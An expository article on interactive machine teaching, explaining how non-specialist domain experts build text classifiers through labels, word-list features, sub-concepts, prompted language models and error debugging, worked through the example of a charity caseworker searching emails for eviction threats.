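# Interactive machine teaching: how domain experts build text classifiers, and what their control can guarantee

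## What interactive machine teaching is

Interactive machine teaching is a way for a person who knows a subject, but not machine learning, to build a machine-learning model by teaching it. The person picks examples, gives the right answer for each, names the ideas that separate one answer from another, checks what the model does and corrects it. Ramos, Meek and colleagues described the approach under this name in *Interactive machine teaching* (2020) and argued that it opens model-building to subject-matter experts. The model is often a text classifier, which assigns each text to a category.

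Interactive machine teaching aims to let domain experts turn their knowledge into a classifier without an engineer in between. For example, a caseworker at a housing charity with no engineer might want to find the emails that report a threat of eviction in an archive of 100,000, so that someone can ring those households. She can recognize such a threat when she reads one, but reading every email at twenty seconds each would take about 555 hours. Searching for the word "eviction" would bring up newsletters and thank-you notes, and would miss the man who writes that his landlord is changing the locks on Friday.

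### Labels, features and the counting of mistakes

The caseworker is the teacher, and the distinction she has in mind, threat or no threat, is the target concept. *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), a position paper from Microsoft Research, defines a concept as a mapping from any example to a label value. Because the mapping covers any example, it includes the emails that nobody has opened.

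A label is the teacher's verdict on one email. A feature is a measurable property of the email that the program may use. One example from Simard and colleagues is a word-list feature, the logarithm of one plus the number of words in the text that are on a given list. The caseworker's list might include "evict", "bailiff" and "repossession". The learner is the algorithm that turns her labels and features into a classifier. A simple learner gives each feature a weight, adds up an email's weighted features, and selects the email if the total passes a cut-off. During training, the learner searches for weights that reproduce the teacher's labels. The finished classifier runs on the whole archive.

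Suppose it selects 1,600 emails, and suppose someone with unlimited patience reads all 100,000 to find out the truth.

| | Reports a threat | Reports no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the classifier | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Not selected | 800 | 97,600 | 98,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the selected emails that belong to the category, here 1,200 out of 1,600, or 75%. Recall is the share of the emails in the category that the classifier selects, here 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67. Accuracy would make this classifier look better than it is. It gets 98.8% of the emails right, but a program that selected nothing would get 98%.

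False alarms are easier to notice than missed households. The caseworker will find the 400 false alarms as she reads the emails the classifier selects. The 800 missed households are among the 98,400 emails it didn't select, one in every 123, and she has no particular reason to read those.

### How the field began

People who need a classifier usually rely on specialists to build it. Simard and colleagues describe how this works in a company's product group. The person with the problem collects data, writes labelling instructions and pays outsiders to label perhaps 50,000 examples, then reads the results, discovers that the instructions were wrong, and starts again. After that, a machine-learning expert chooses the algorithm and engineers build the features. One round typically takes weeks, and the charity could not afford the labels.

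Even experts inside such a project can have little direct say. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes biochemists who criticised a grouping of protein structures in meetings, and machine-learning practitioners who then adjusted the settings and returned with a new grouping.

Interactive machine learning aimed to shorten that loop. Ware and colleagues used the phrase in *Interactive machine learning* (2001), two years before histories of the field usually begin. Their users built classifiers by hand in a two-dimensional visual interface, often without help from a learning algorithm. The users did well when a few attributes were enough for a good prediction, but standard algorithms had the advantage when many attributes interacted. Fails and Olsen then brought the term into the study of human-computer interaction with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their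 tool, Crayons, let people train an image classifier by painting some pixels as foreground and others as background. The system showed its new division of the picture, and the user painted again wherever it was wrong. Amershi and colleagues take from Crayons the premise of much later work, that people adjust their input in response to the learner's output.

Microsoft applied the idea to web-scale data. Its *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)* (2015) offered an interface for building classifiers that required no machine-learning or engineering skills. Two years later, Simard and colleagues set out the wider programme. They distinguished machine-learning research, which tries to improve the learner, from machine-teaching research, which tries to make the teacher more productive. They argued for machine teaching partly because there are far more domain experts (tens of millions,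 by their estimate) than machine-learning experts (tens of thousands). They had in mind problems with plenty of unlabelled text and a concept that takes knowledge to explain, such as a paralegal's search through hundreds of thousands of briefs. Where labelled data is practically limitless, as in predicting clicks, they recommended just using a powerful algorithm.

They also wanted the teacher to go beyond labelling by choosing examples, providing features, and breaking concepts into simpler ones. Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, makes a similar distinction between training a machine, by showing it inputs with their expected outputs, and teaching it, with the kinds of definitions, concepts and demonstrations people use to teach each other. Pinhanez thinks labels alone convey too little of what experts know, and that labelling bores them.

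For *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) watched six people with more than a year's practice in machine teaching build a classifier for articles about films and television from a pool of 90,000 documents. In 35 minutes, these teachers gave an average of 69 labels and made 7 features. That is fewer than one label per thousand documents, so almost all the texts the classifier handles are ones its teacher never saw.

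Simard and colleagues nonetheless wanted teachers to be able to "create and debug any concept function to an arbitrary level of accuracy" without understanding the algorithm. This aim comes with conditions on the features and the learner, which the engineers who install the system, not the caseworker, have to meet.

### The other machine teaching

A separate line of research uses "machine teaching" to mean the problem of finding an optimal training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model (Zhu, 2015, *Machine Teaching*). Here the teacher already knows the exact target model and looks for the set of examples that will convey it to the learner with the least effort.

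*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can save. In its example, adapted here to the charity, every email has a single score, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every email at or above some cut-off is a threat. The learner has to locate the cut-off to within 0.001.

- With randomly drawn emails it needs on the order of 1,000 labels, because the gap between neighbouring examples shrinks only in proportion to their number.
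- If the learner picks each email itself, it can halve the remaining interval with every question, and about 10 labels are enough (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024).
- A teacher who knows the cut-off needs 2 labels, for one email just below it and one just above.

In active learning, the learner chooses which documents to ask about, and the person only labels them. Interactive machine teaching leaves that choice to the person, who can still let the learner choose for a while. Wall and colleagues built a tool with six ways to fetch the next document, including keyword search, random sampling and uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling, the common form of active learning, fetches a document that the model classifies with low confidence.

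It is debatable how far apart the two meanings of machine teaching are. Wall and colleagues say that Zhu's definition addresses a different problem from theirs. Zhu and colleagues list a domain expert who trains a text classifier as one case within their scheme, and expect that an expert who can pick or write the ideal examples will do far better than active learning. The caseworker cannot do this, because she has no cut-off to place examples on either side of. Simard and colleagues argue that teachers do not know the program running in their heads, and that if they did, they would write it down and not need machine learning.

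The calculation is relevant to the caseworker because it shows that what an example teaches depends on the learner. Zhu and colleagues consider teaching a straight line through the origin with one labelled point. Suppose the intended slope is 2 and the point is x = 1, y = 2. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line, recovers the slope exactly. Ridge regression, a variant that pulls slopes towards zero, computes xy ÷ (x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 1 the result is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, half the intended slope. To produce a slope of 2, the teacher must give the false label y = 4. A teacher who knows the algorithm can make that correction, but the caseworker gives honest labels without knowing how her learner works. Interactive machine teaching is meant to spare her from needing that knowledge.

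### Writing a definition instead of labelling

Large language models let a teacher describe categories instead of labelling examples. Maddock, Leitner and Wu (2026), in *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models*, report this change at Google, where researchers without engineering skills want to sort survey comments into categories. The project began in late 2022 with one yes-or-no classifier per category, and product teams could train new ones on their own labelled comments. Few did, because making a large enough training set took at least as long as sorting the comments by hand. The second version gives Gemini, Google's language model, each comment along with the name and a plain-English description of each category. It needs no training labels, and most of the work now goes into rewording the descriptions.

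Our caseworker could do the same in an afternoon. She might write, "The sender reports that a landlord, lender or court is trying to make someone leave their home." The pre-trained model is then the learner, and the definition is the teacher's input.

Older methods still have their uses. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that conventional classifiers, given enough labels, can often predict well with a tiny fraction of the computing that large language models need. Some people also find it easier to judge examples than to define a category. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model, and found that users with intuitive but ill-defined preferences favoured labelling. A caseworker who has never had to decide whether a mortgage repossession counts as an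 eviction may also prefer to label examples.

The model may not follow the definition it is given. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, tested more than a thousand prompts for finding psychological states in people's writing. They warn that there is "no guarantee" that a model's classifications match the researcher's understanding of the category. Compared with an ineffective prompt, the best wording improved agreement with human coders by as much as 22% for a category close to everyday use, and by as much as 65% for one that leaned on theory. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that slightly incorrect definitions led a model to incorrect answers, but that it went back to giving correct ones when the definitions were plainly incorrect. A plausible reading is that it fell back on what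 the label ordinarily means. That helps if the teacher has made a slip, but less so if the charity has good reason to define eviction in an unusual way.

### Three kinds of control

Control over the teaching means choosing the emails, labels, features and definition that go into training. The caseworker has a great deal of this control. With a language model, she has somewhat less than it appears because, as Anglin and colleagues note, researchers fully control the prompt but not the pre-training.

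Control over the test is separate from control over training. It covers which emails are used to check the classifier, who labels them and what score is good enough. Simard and colleagues give the teacher a lot of control over training, but they put both the criteria for quality and the effective search for new errors outside the scope of their paper. Wall and colleagues assume that the teacher has no ready-made test set and can judge the model by reading documents the model has selected. In the charity's archive, that procedure would find the 400 false alarms but none of the 800 missed households.

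Classifiers built with language models still need a test. Maddock and colleagues know of no reliable way to measure performance without a hand-labelled test set, and they happened to have old comments that a researcher had already sorted. They add that the same comment can receive a different category on a second run, and that understanding the scores takes some knowledge of machine learning. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners and found that test sets were often informal collections. They propose growing the test set alongside the prompt, so that every failure someone notices becomes a permanent test case. This gives the teacher more control over the test, but once a case has helped to shape the prompt, a pass on that case is weak evidence about new ones. Anglin and colleagues guard against this by validating the chosen prompt on a sample they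 had not used to choose it.

Another kind of control is over the learned behaviour, meaning what the classifier does on every email, including the 98,400 it leaves unselected and those that arrive next year. The charity needs this kind. Suppose the caseworker labels 70 emails, and the word "eviction" appears in every threat among them and in none of the others. She wants to catch threats in any wording, but her labels fit a rule that looks only for "eviction" equally well. A classifier that follows this rule agrees with all her labels but misses the email from the man whose landlord is changing the locks, because it doesn't contain the word.

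The question is whether control over the teaching guarantees control over what the classifier learns to do on texts that nobody has checked. Simard and colleagues would fix the error on the email about the locks by having the caseworker label it and add a feature for the other ways landlords force people out, but the caseworker has to find the email first.

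## How an expert teaches a text classifier, step by step

Searching for an email that the classifier gets wrong is one step in a loop. The caseworker finds a text, labels it, lets the learner retrain, inspects the errors, repairs what she can and searches again. Simard and colleagues wrote this alternation between searching and repairing as an algorithm for a person to follow.

The caseworker searches the unlabelled emails for one that the current classifier gets wrong, labels it and adds it to the training set. She repeats this while the training set is realizable, which means that some setting of the learner's weights reproduces all her labels. If the set stops being realizable, she first checks her labels and corrects any mistakes. If the labels are right, the learner cannot represent a distinction that she can see. She supplies it by adding or editing a feature, by training a separate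 classifier whose output becomes a feature, or by changing the stated relations between concepts. Once the training set is realizable again, she resumes the search.

Suppose the learner has a single feature, the word list "evict", "bailiff" and "repossession". Neither the email about the locks nor a thank-you note contains any of these words, so both get the same score. If the caseworker labels the first a threat and the second not, no weights can fit both labels. Simard and colleagues call this feature blindness. More labels won't fix it, but a second list with "locks", "locked out" and "belongings outside" will, at least for these two emails.

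The caseworker can also answer "undecided", which keeps an email out of training. She might do this because she hasn't made up her mind or because no available feature could explain the email. This saves her time, but the finished classifier will still have to select or reject every email of that kind.

The loop has no natural end. Simard and colleagues suggest a simple stopping rule in which the teacher pauses after spending a set amount of time or money. This limits the time and money the charity spends, but not how many households the classifier still misses.

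Microsoft's PICL starts training and scoring automatically after each change the teacher makes. This takes very little time with a simple learner. *ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier Microsoft tool that scored more than 40,000 documents a second on each processor core, so one core could rescore the charity's whole archive in under three seconds. Both tools also label each new text with the model's current guess, and the teacher corrects the wrong labels. Correcting them helps her see where the model is weak, though a tired caseworker could easily miss one.

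### From a word list to a probability

Logistic regression, the learner in Microsoft's early experiments, adds up an email's weighted features and a constant to get a number z, then converts z into a probability, p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the classifier usually selects emails that score above 0.5.

Let f be the caseworker's word-list feature, the natural logarithm of one plus the number of listed threat words in an email, and suppose z = −2 + 3f. An email with no listed words has f = 0 and z = −2, so p is about 0.12. One listed word gives f = 0.69 and z = 0.08, so p rises to 0.52. Because of the logarithm, each further word raises z by less than the one before.

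With these weights, a newspaper story that mentions an eviction once also scores 0.52, which is a false alarm. The caseworker corrects this by adding a "news article" list, with words such as "journalist" and "article". This list becomes feature g, with a weight of −4, so z = −2 + 3f − 4g.

| Email | Threat words | News words | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
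| Tenant facing eviction | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Tenant facing eviction, bailiff due | 2 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| News story about an eviction | 1 | 1 | −2.69 | 0.06 |
| Tenant facing eviction who read the charity's article | 1 | 1 | −2.69 | 0.06 |

The repair removes the false alarm, but it also makes the classifier miss a household. The email from the tenant who mentions the article has the same counts as the news story, so the learner gives both the same score. With these weights, the tenant's email would need four threat words to score above 0.5. The caseworker will notice that the news story is no longer among the selected emails, but she may never notice that the tenant's email is missing.

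The weights above are fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real tool, she supplies only the lists and the labels, and the learner refits all the weights after every edit. A news list gets a negative weight if its words appear mostly in emails she has labelled as no threat. The refit also changes the −2 and the 3, so a new list can change the score of an email that contains none of its words.

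The feature counts matches and ignores which words they are. Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, point out that this can help or hurt. A learner that has seen "bailiff" in labelled emails will treat "repossession" the same way, even if no labelled email contains it. But one ambiguous word can spoil a list. In their example, a list of months contains "May" and so matches "May I help you". The caseworker would have the same trouble with "notice", which can mean a document sent to a tenant or be used as a verb.

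To deal with this, Jandot and colleagues trained a second model on a large body of unlabelled text to estimate, from the surrounding words, how likely a word is to belong to the list. The feature then matches unlisted words in similar contexts and ignores listed words in unrelated contexts. For a classifier of health web pages, this raised the chance that a random health page would score higher than a random other page from 86.4% to 95.1%. The model can also suggest words to add to the list. Given only January, February and March, it suggested the other months, some misspellings, and months in German and French. The teacher has a little less control, because the match now depends partly on a model of context that she did not write.

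A good list also has to work on emails that nobody has labelled yet. Jandot and colleagues advise a teacher who discovers that the learner has no feature for "piano" to add one for musical instruments as a class. Likewise, the caseworker should add the various ways of shutting someone out of their home rather than the word "Friday", although either would fix the error on the locks email. Simard and colleagues call features chosen by a teacher immune to over-training (fitting the accidents of the training set), since she creates them independently of that set. This seems inconsistent with their own loop, in which she adds features because a training example has gone wrong. Whether such a feature generalizes depends on what she infers from that example.

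The ICE experiments show how gaps in a teacher's word lists can hurt a classifier. Members of the research team each built a web-page classifier in three to seven hours, using 400 to 800 labels and 30 to 70 features, most of them word lists. The comparison model used about 330,000 labels and a standard bag of words, which has one feature for each common word or phrase. At 80% precision, the teacher's cooking classifier reached 90% recall, against 93% for the comparison model. For video games, the figures were 43% and 82%. The games classifier missed pages about "clans" because its teacher did not know that the word can mean a group of players. Results improved when the researchers kept the teachers' labels but replaced their lists with the bag of words. But short lists are much easier to understand. Jandot and colleagues used 24 to 27 lists for each task, while even a compressed bag-of-words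 model needed almost 7,000 words.

### Six ways to find the next text

The caseworker can only repair errors she finds. MATE, the tool that Wall and colleagues built, has six ways to fetch a document, and each would show her a different part of the archive.

Keyword search is the usual way to start when the category is rare. In the ICE paper's example, book reviews make up one web page in ten thousand, so a classifier that needs a thousand of them would require labelling about ten million randomly sampled pages. One in 50 emails in the charity's archive is a threat, so finding 20 at random would take about 1,000 emails and five and a half hours. A search for "eviction" might turn up 20 in a few minutes. But keyword search misses whatever the caseworker does not think to search for, as when someone building a recipe classifier forgets a whole cuisine.

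Random sampling needs no such foresight. It shows her what most of the archive looks like and supplies ordinary emails as negative examples, including kinds she would never have thought of. But it often misses rare cases. If 40 of the 100,000 emails are about changed locks, a random sample of 500, which takes nearly three hours to read, has only an 18% chance of including even one.

Uncertainty sampling selects emails with a score near 0.5. With the first set of weights above, these are the emails with exactly one threat word, and labelling them helps to settle where the boundary lies. The locks email scores 0.12, as do tens of thousands of emails on other subjects, so uncertainty sampling does not select it. In 2017 Simard and colleagues called uncertainty sampling "a trivial and uninteresting case", because ambiguous examples do not help a teacher think of new concepts. The earlier ICE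 paper, by many of the same researchers, was more hopeful and presented active learning as a remedy for the teacher's ignorance, since she can label an item correctly without having thought to look for it. But ICE's active learning favoured higher scores, to avoid the many documents that the model scored near zero. It would select unfamiliar emails that resemble known threats, but not the locks email.

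The caseworker can also ask for emails that match a particular feature. This is the quickest way to find out that "notice" matches "I notice your office is closed on Mondays". It cannot show her a threat that the list misses, so she can use it to check whether a list is too broad, but not whether it is too narrow.

MATE looks for likely errors by comparing the teacher's model with a bag-of-words model and fetching documents on which they probably disagree. The bag-of-words model can use words that are on none of the teacher's lists. If several labelled threats mention a landlord, the bag-of-words model may give the locks email a high score while the list-based model gives it a low one, so MATE shows her the email. This is the only one of the six methods that searches directly for gaps in her lists. It still misses errors that both models make, and a shared error is likely when no labelled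 threat resembles the one she is missing.

The last method fetches predicted positives, the emails that the classifier selects. If the caseworker reads 50 of these, drawn at random, and 38 report a threat, she can estimate precision at 76%, but she still doesn't know recall. For example, the earlier classifier selected 1,600 emails, while another might select only 200, of which 150 are real threats. Both have a precision of 75%, and a batch of 50 from either would look much the same, but the earlier classifier finds 60% of the 2,000 threatened households and the other finds 7.5%.

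Simard and colleagues recommend combining filters, for instance by searching for a phrase among the documents that the current classifier scores low. The caseworker could search for "landlord" among emails that score below 0.2. This would find the email from the man with the changed locks and is probably the best use of her next ten minutes, but she has to think of the word "landlord" first.

Because she searches for examples, her training set has a very different mix of emails from the archive. ICE displays the numbers of positive and negative labels to encourage a balance, so threats might make up half of her labelled emails but only 2% of the archive. Suppose the emails of each kind are otherwise typical. If a model trained on this set gives an email from the archive a score of 0.5, that email has only a 2% chance of being a threat. Simard and colleagues accept the mismatch. They want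 the teacher to aim for a classifier that is right about every example, just as a sorting program works on any list, however its items are distributed. They also warn that the mismatch makes the classifier harder to evaluate.

### Sub-concepts and the relations between them

In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2019) gave teachers office materials and had people act as the learning system. They found that the teachers expressed more than labels. Concept editing means changing the features, sub-concepts, rules or definitions that the system uses for the task. Its simplest form is editing word lists.

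A list of words cannot capture some ideas. The word "locks" appears in emails about changed locks, but also in emails about lost keys and canal holidays. The caseworker can train a separate small classifier for the sub-concept "landlord shuts tenant out", with its own labels and lists. Its score then becomes a feature of the main classifier. Simard and colleagues give the example of a gardening classifier that uses one classifier for bonsai, which belongs to gardening, and another for botanical gardens, which the teacher wants to exclude. Retraining a sub-concept can change the main classifier, so they propose training the classifiers in one solution together and keeping any borrowed from elsewhere at a fixed version until the teacher updates them.

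The teacher can also state how concepts relate, for example that tennis implies sport, or that tennis and soccer exclude each other. These statements apply to all examples at once, which helps when she changes her mind. In the gardening case, the teacher at first counts pages about botanical gardens as gardening and later decides that they are something else. If she has labelled every page only "gardening" or "not gardening", she must find the botanical pages and relabel them one at a time. If she labelled them as botanical gardens from the start, she can move that sub-concept out of gardening and their labels update. This edit takes the same time however many pages she has labelled. Simard and colleagues say that the extra labelling does not help the learning algorithm and is entirely for the teacher.

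For the charity, the awkward sub-concept might be mortgage repossession. Suppose another organization takes over those cases. If the caseworker anticipated the distinction and labelled repossessions as a separate sub-concept, she only has to change one relation. Otherwise, she has to reread every email she labelled a threat, which would take over an hour for 200 emails. Even with the separate sub-concept, the change is exact only for the emails she labelled. For the rest of the archive, it depends on how well a classifier recognizes repossessions, and any it misses may still be selected as threats.

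Simard and colleagues have high hopes for this kind of decomposition. They report asking dozens of software engineers whether they could write Tetris, and all said yes, most expecting to need less than a month. Machine-learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a computer to recognize kitchen utensils. Simard and colleagues attribute the engineers' confidence to their habit of breaking a problem into modules, and argue that teachers could acquire the same habit. The analogy is weakest where the caseworker most needs it, because she can only break a concept into parts that she can name. An engineer can say what a Tetris module should do with any input and test it against that, but the caseworker can recognize a threat without being able to say what makes it one, as Simard and colleagues observe about teachers.

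### Label Sleuth and the pre-trained learner

A pre-trained learner comes with its own features. *Label Sleuth* (Shnarch, Halfon and colleagues, 2022) describes a free, open-source tool from IBM Research and its collaborators in which the teacher writes no features. The paper's imagined user is a Wikipedia editor who wants to find sentences about animal habitats.

She uploads the articles, already split into sentences, and creates a category called "Habitat". She searches for phrases such as "lives in" and labels what she finds. Once she has 20 positive examples, the tool trains a classifier in the background. From then on, it uses uncertainty sampling to suggest what to label next and retrains after every 20 new labels. She can review and correct the predicted positives at any time. To help her find labeling mistakes, the tool also lists labels that differ from the predictions of a model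 trained on her other labels, and pairs of similar sentences that she gave opposite labels.

The tool does not require negative labels. If there are fewer than two negatives for each positive, it picks unlabelled texts at random and trains on them as if they were negative. This is sensible when the category is rare, but it adds labels that the teacher never gave. If the caseworker labelled 20 threats and no negatives, the learner would get 40 random emails marked as harmless, and on average just under one of them would be from a household about to lose its home.

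By default, Label Sleuth combines two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. One uses a bag of words. The other uses GloVe, a ready-made table that represents each word as a list of numbers. These numbers are computed from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. A classifier that learns from emails containing "evicted" may therefore also respond to "ousted", even without a word list connecting the two. The tool can also run BERT, a larger pre-trained language model that takes a word's context into account. Shnarch and colleagues found that using the fast classifier for most rounds and BERT only at the end gave F1 scores comparable to using BERT throughout.

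Their report of early use is encouraging but limited. A legal user spent six hours building a classifier for high-risk clauses in long contracts, and estimated that it saved 80% of the time a full review would have taken. This is only one person's estimate, and it would count time saved by missing risky clauses as well as time saved by skipping harmless ones. Researchers building a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines said that, besides collecting labels, the tool helped them refine the definitions of their categories.

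To check the classifier, the tool draws 50 predicted positives for the teacher to label and computes the precision. It then adds those 50 to the training set, so they can't be used as an independent test of the next model. Shnarch and colleagues reject cross-validation, the usual method of repeatedly holding back part of the labelled data for testing, because searching and active learning have made the labelled texts unrepresentative. They consider it impractical to estimate recall for rare categories because it would require very many test labels.

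A Label Sleuth user can label a sentence as being about a habitat but cannot mark which words make it so. *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) describes a system meant to let teachers of a pre-trained model do this. The system sorts students' questions by intent. For "How do I turn in an assignment?", the teacher labels the intent as "submission", marks which words matter and which do not, and approves replacements such as "submit" for "turn". The system uses these answers to write about 16 variations of each question and trains DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on them. The teacher influences the model's features indirectly, through this extra training data.

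After about 200 taught examples, the error rate was 4.2% lower in relative terms than with active learning on labels alone, and 14.9% lower than with labels on random examples. Each example took four to eight times as long to teach as to label. Both teachers were authors who knew how the results would be measured, so the small gain over active learning is weak evidence of what a caseworker would achieve. She can still use the finding that automatically replacing important words with dictionary synonyms slightly increased the error rate, while replacements the teacher had checked reduced it.

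### A written definition as the concept

With a prompted language model, the caseworker replaces the word lists and the training set with her sentence about a landlord, lender or court trying to make someone leave their home. The model's weights don't change, so instead of retraining the model, she edits the definition and runs the model again.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* describes a tool that works this way, built for filtering comments on YouTube videos. The user describes a kind of comment to remove and can add a few examples to remove or keep. The tool combines this with its developers' standing instructions and sends it to GPT-4 with ten comments at a time. It sends each description separately so that it can show which ones led to a comment's removal. The researchers chose not to have the model explain its decisions because such explanations might confuse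 users and earlier studies had found them inaccurate. Users can click a button to get a suggested rewording, meant to help the model understand their description better.

The caseworker would probably see the benefit on the first run. The definition covers changed locks without mentioning them, and a capable model will very likely select the locks email. If it also selects newspaper stories, she can add "Do not include news reports." That sentence replaces the news list, but it has no weight that she can look up or calculate. The email from the tenant who mentions the charity's article scored 0.06 under the word lists, and anyone could work out why with a calculator. A language model may well classify that email correctly, but she would have to find or write a similar one and run the model on it to know.

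The teacher can then move botanical gardens out of the gardening concept by rewriting a sentence, even if she never set them up as a sub-concept. If she keeps a set of labelled pages to test the classifier, she still has to relabel the botanical garden pages in it. Otherwise, answers that are correct under her new definition will count as errors.

| What the teacher can change | Word lists with logistic regression | Label Sleuth | Prompted language model |
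|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of texts | Decides what enters training | Decides most of what enters training | Decides what she checks, and which examples go into the prompt |
| Labels | Set the weights | Set the weights | Affect the model only as examples in the prompt |
| Word lists | Are the features | Help only in searching | Can go into the prompt as instructions |
| Sub-concepts | Separate classifiers used as features | Separate yes-or-no categories | Separate descriptions, or clauses in one |
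| Relations between concepts | She edits them directly | No control for this | She states them in words |

The expert still chooses texts after all these changes, but for a different purpose. With word lists, labelling an email can be enough to change the classifier. With a prompt, the email shows her an error, which she must then fix by rewording the prompt or including the email as an example. In the experiment with YouTube comments, prompts performed better overall than labels or rules, but the gains often levelled off within five minutes, and users began adding misclassified comments as examples or writing prompts that read like rules.

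With a pre-trained model, the caseworker no longer chooses the representation, meaning the properties of a text that the learner can use and the texts that count as similar. When she used word lists she chose all of it, so the learner could not take changed locks into account until she supplied a list. GloVe, BERT and language models come with similarities computed from other people's writing. This mostly helps her, because she does not have to list every way of losing a home. But if the model keeps selecting emails from volunteers who are "giving notice" and moving out of the area, she can only label more of these emails or describe the exception, and then check whether it worked. In a word list, she could delete "notice" and be certain that the word would no longer count towards a threat.

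## What can be proved about a teacher's control

When the caseworker deletes "notice" from a word list, she knows exactly what she has changed. She would have far more control if she could achieve the goal Simard and colleagues set, which is to teach any concept to an arbitrary level of accuracy. Controlling the teaching would then amount to controlling the classifier's learned behaviour.

Simard and colleagues present this as the aim of a set of requirements but do not prove it. Other papers, some by members of the same group, make parts of it precise enough to check.

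### What the claim requires

The teacher needs a feature language that can express any distinction she sees, and the distinction has to be meaningful. A hash, a string of characters computed from a document, differs between almost any two emails, but the difference has nothing to do with what the emails mean.

Adding features must also enlarge the set of rules the learner can return. The usual measure of this is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of texts that the learner can fit however they are labelled. For a learner that adds up weighted features, it is the number of features plus one. With seven word lists as features, such a learner can fit any labels on eight suitably different emails.

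The last requirement on the system is that more labels bring the learner closer to the best rule its features allow, a property statisticians call consistency. The standard theory of consistency assumes that the classifier learns from texts drawn at random from the same source as the texts it will later classify, but the caseworker finds most of hers by searching. Simard and colleagues prefer learners that tolerate such a mismatch, but this preference does not guarantee consistency.

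They also assume that the teacher has a vast pool of unlabelled text containing every kind of example that will turn up in practice, and that some combination of features and trained sub-concepts can express her target concept. They expect her to make labelling mistakes and rely on her to correct them.

The proofs about debugging use a different, simpler notion of consistency, from *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016). Meek's consistent learner fits every training label if any rule available to it can do so. This definition doesn't cover unlabelled texts, but it lets a teacher reason about what has gone wrong.

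### Four kinds of error

Meek sorts the possible faults into four types.

- In a mislabelling error, the teacher's label contradicts her own target concept. The caseworker clicks "no threat" on an email from a tenant who is expecting bailiffs.
- In a representation error, the labels are right but no available rule fits them all. The features may give two different emails the same values, or the rules may be too simple to use the features properly.
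- In a learner error, some available rule fits all the labels, but the algorithm returns a different one.
- A boundary error is a wrong prediction on an unlabelled text that disappears once the teacher labels the text and retrains.

The type of error depends on both the learner and the email. For a learner that uses a single word list, the email about the locks is a representation error, because it gets the same score as a thank-you note that the caseworker has labelled harmless. A learner with a separate feature for every word can use "locks", so for that learner the same email is probably a boundary error, which one more label would fix.

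Meek proves that these types cover every error. Take any email that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose it is in the training set. If the training set contains a wrong label, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are right but no available rule fits them, there is a representation error. If some available rule does fit them, the learner has failed to return such a rule, which is a learner error.

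Now suppose the email is outside the training set, and the classifier gets every training email right. The teacher adds the email with its correct label and retrains. If the new classifier gets everything in the enlarged set right, the mistake was a boundary error. If it doesn't, there is now an error inside the training set, and the argument in the previous paragraph applies.

The proof shows that at least one fault exists, but not that this fault caused the mistake the teacher is looking at. One mislabelled newsletter counts as a mislabelling error, even if the classifier got the email she is worried about wrong because a word list was missing.

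Using a consistent learner removes learner errors by definition. Meek shows that plain logistic regression, which selects the weights that give the teacher's labels the highest joint probability, is consistent. If some weights separate the threats from the rest, multiplying them by ever larger numbers moves that probability towards 1. A model that misclassifies a training email gives that email's label a probability of at most 0.5, so the joint probability cannot exceed 0.5. Logistic regression therefore never selects a model with a training error when an error-free one is available.

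The guarantee fails if the learner penalizes large weights, a common technique called regularization. Suppose the caseworker has labelled ten emails, and the only threat among them is also the only one with a listed word, so a rule based on the list can fit all ten. As the penalty grows, the weight on the list shrinks towards zero, and every email's probability moves towards 0.1, the share of threats among the labels. The classifier then classifies the only threat in its training data as not a threat. The teacher can detect this error by retraining with a weaker penalty.

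People use the penalty because it often improves predictions on new texts, and Meek accepts that an inconsistent learner may sometimes be the better choice. So a learner that is easy to debug may not make the fewest mistakes on the rest of the archive.

### Errors that only the teacher can identify

With a consistent learner, a training error must be a mislabelling error or a representation error, and no program can always determine which. Meek's example has two texts, one labelled positive and the other negative, with no feature to separate them. The program receives the same data whether every text belongs to the category and the negative label is a mistake, or both labels are right and the teacher still has to supply the feature that distinguishes the texts.

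For example, two tenants each write that their landlord "wants the house back", and the caseworker labels only one of the emails a threat. Only she can say whether she was careless or noticed that the landlord in the other email has since changed his mind.

Software can at least help a teacher by showing her a small set of labelled emails that no available rule fits, which Meek calls an invalidation set. Suppose the only feature is the number of threat words, and the classifier should select a tenant's email with one but reject a thank-you note with none and a legal newsletter with fifteen. A single cut-off can classify any two of these emails correctly, but not all three. If the labels are right, the three emails together prove that the feature is inadequate.

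For a linear learner, which selects a text when a weighted sum of its features passes a cut-off, an invalidation set never needs more emails than the number of features plus two. This follows from a geometric theorem Kirchberger published in 1903. With 30 word lists as features, the caseworker might have to compare 32 emails to find the problem. For a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each text the label of the most similar labelled text, the set never needs more than two emails. Meek assumes that a teacher can correct a wrong label once she sees it, but acknowledges that a teacher who is unsure of her own category may not be able to.

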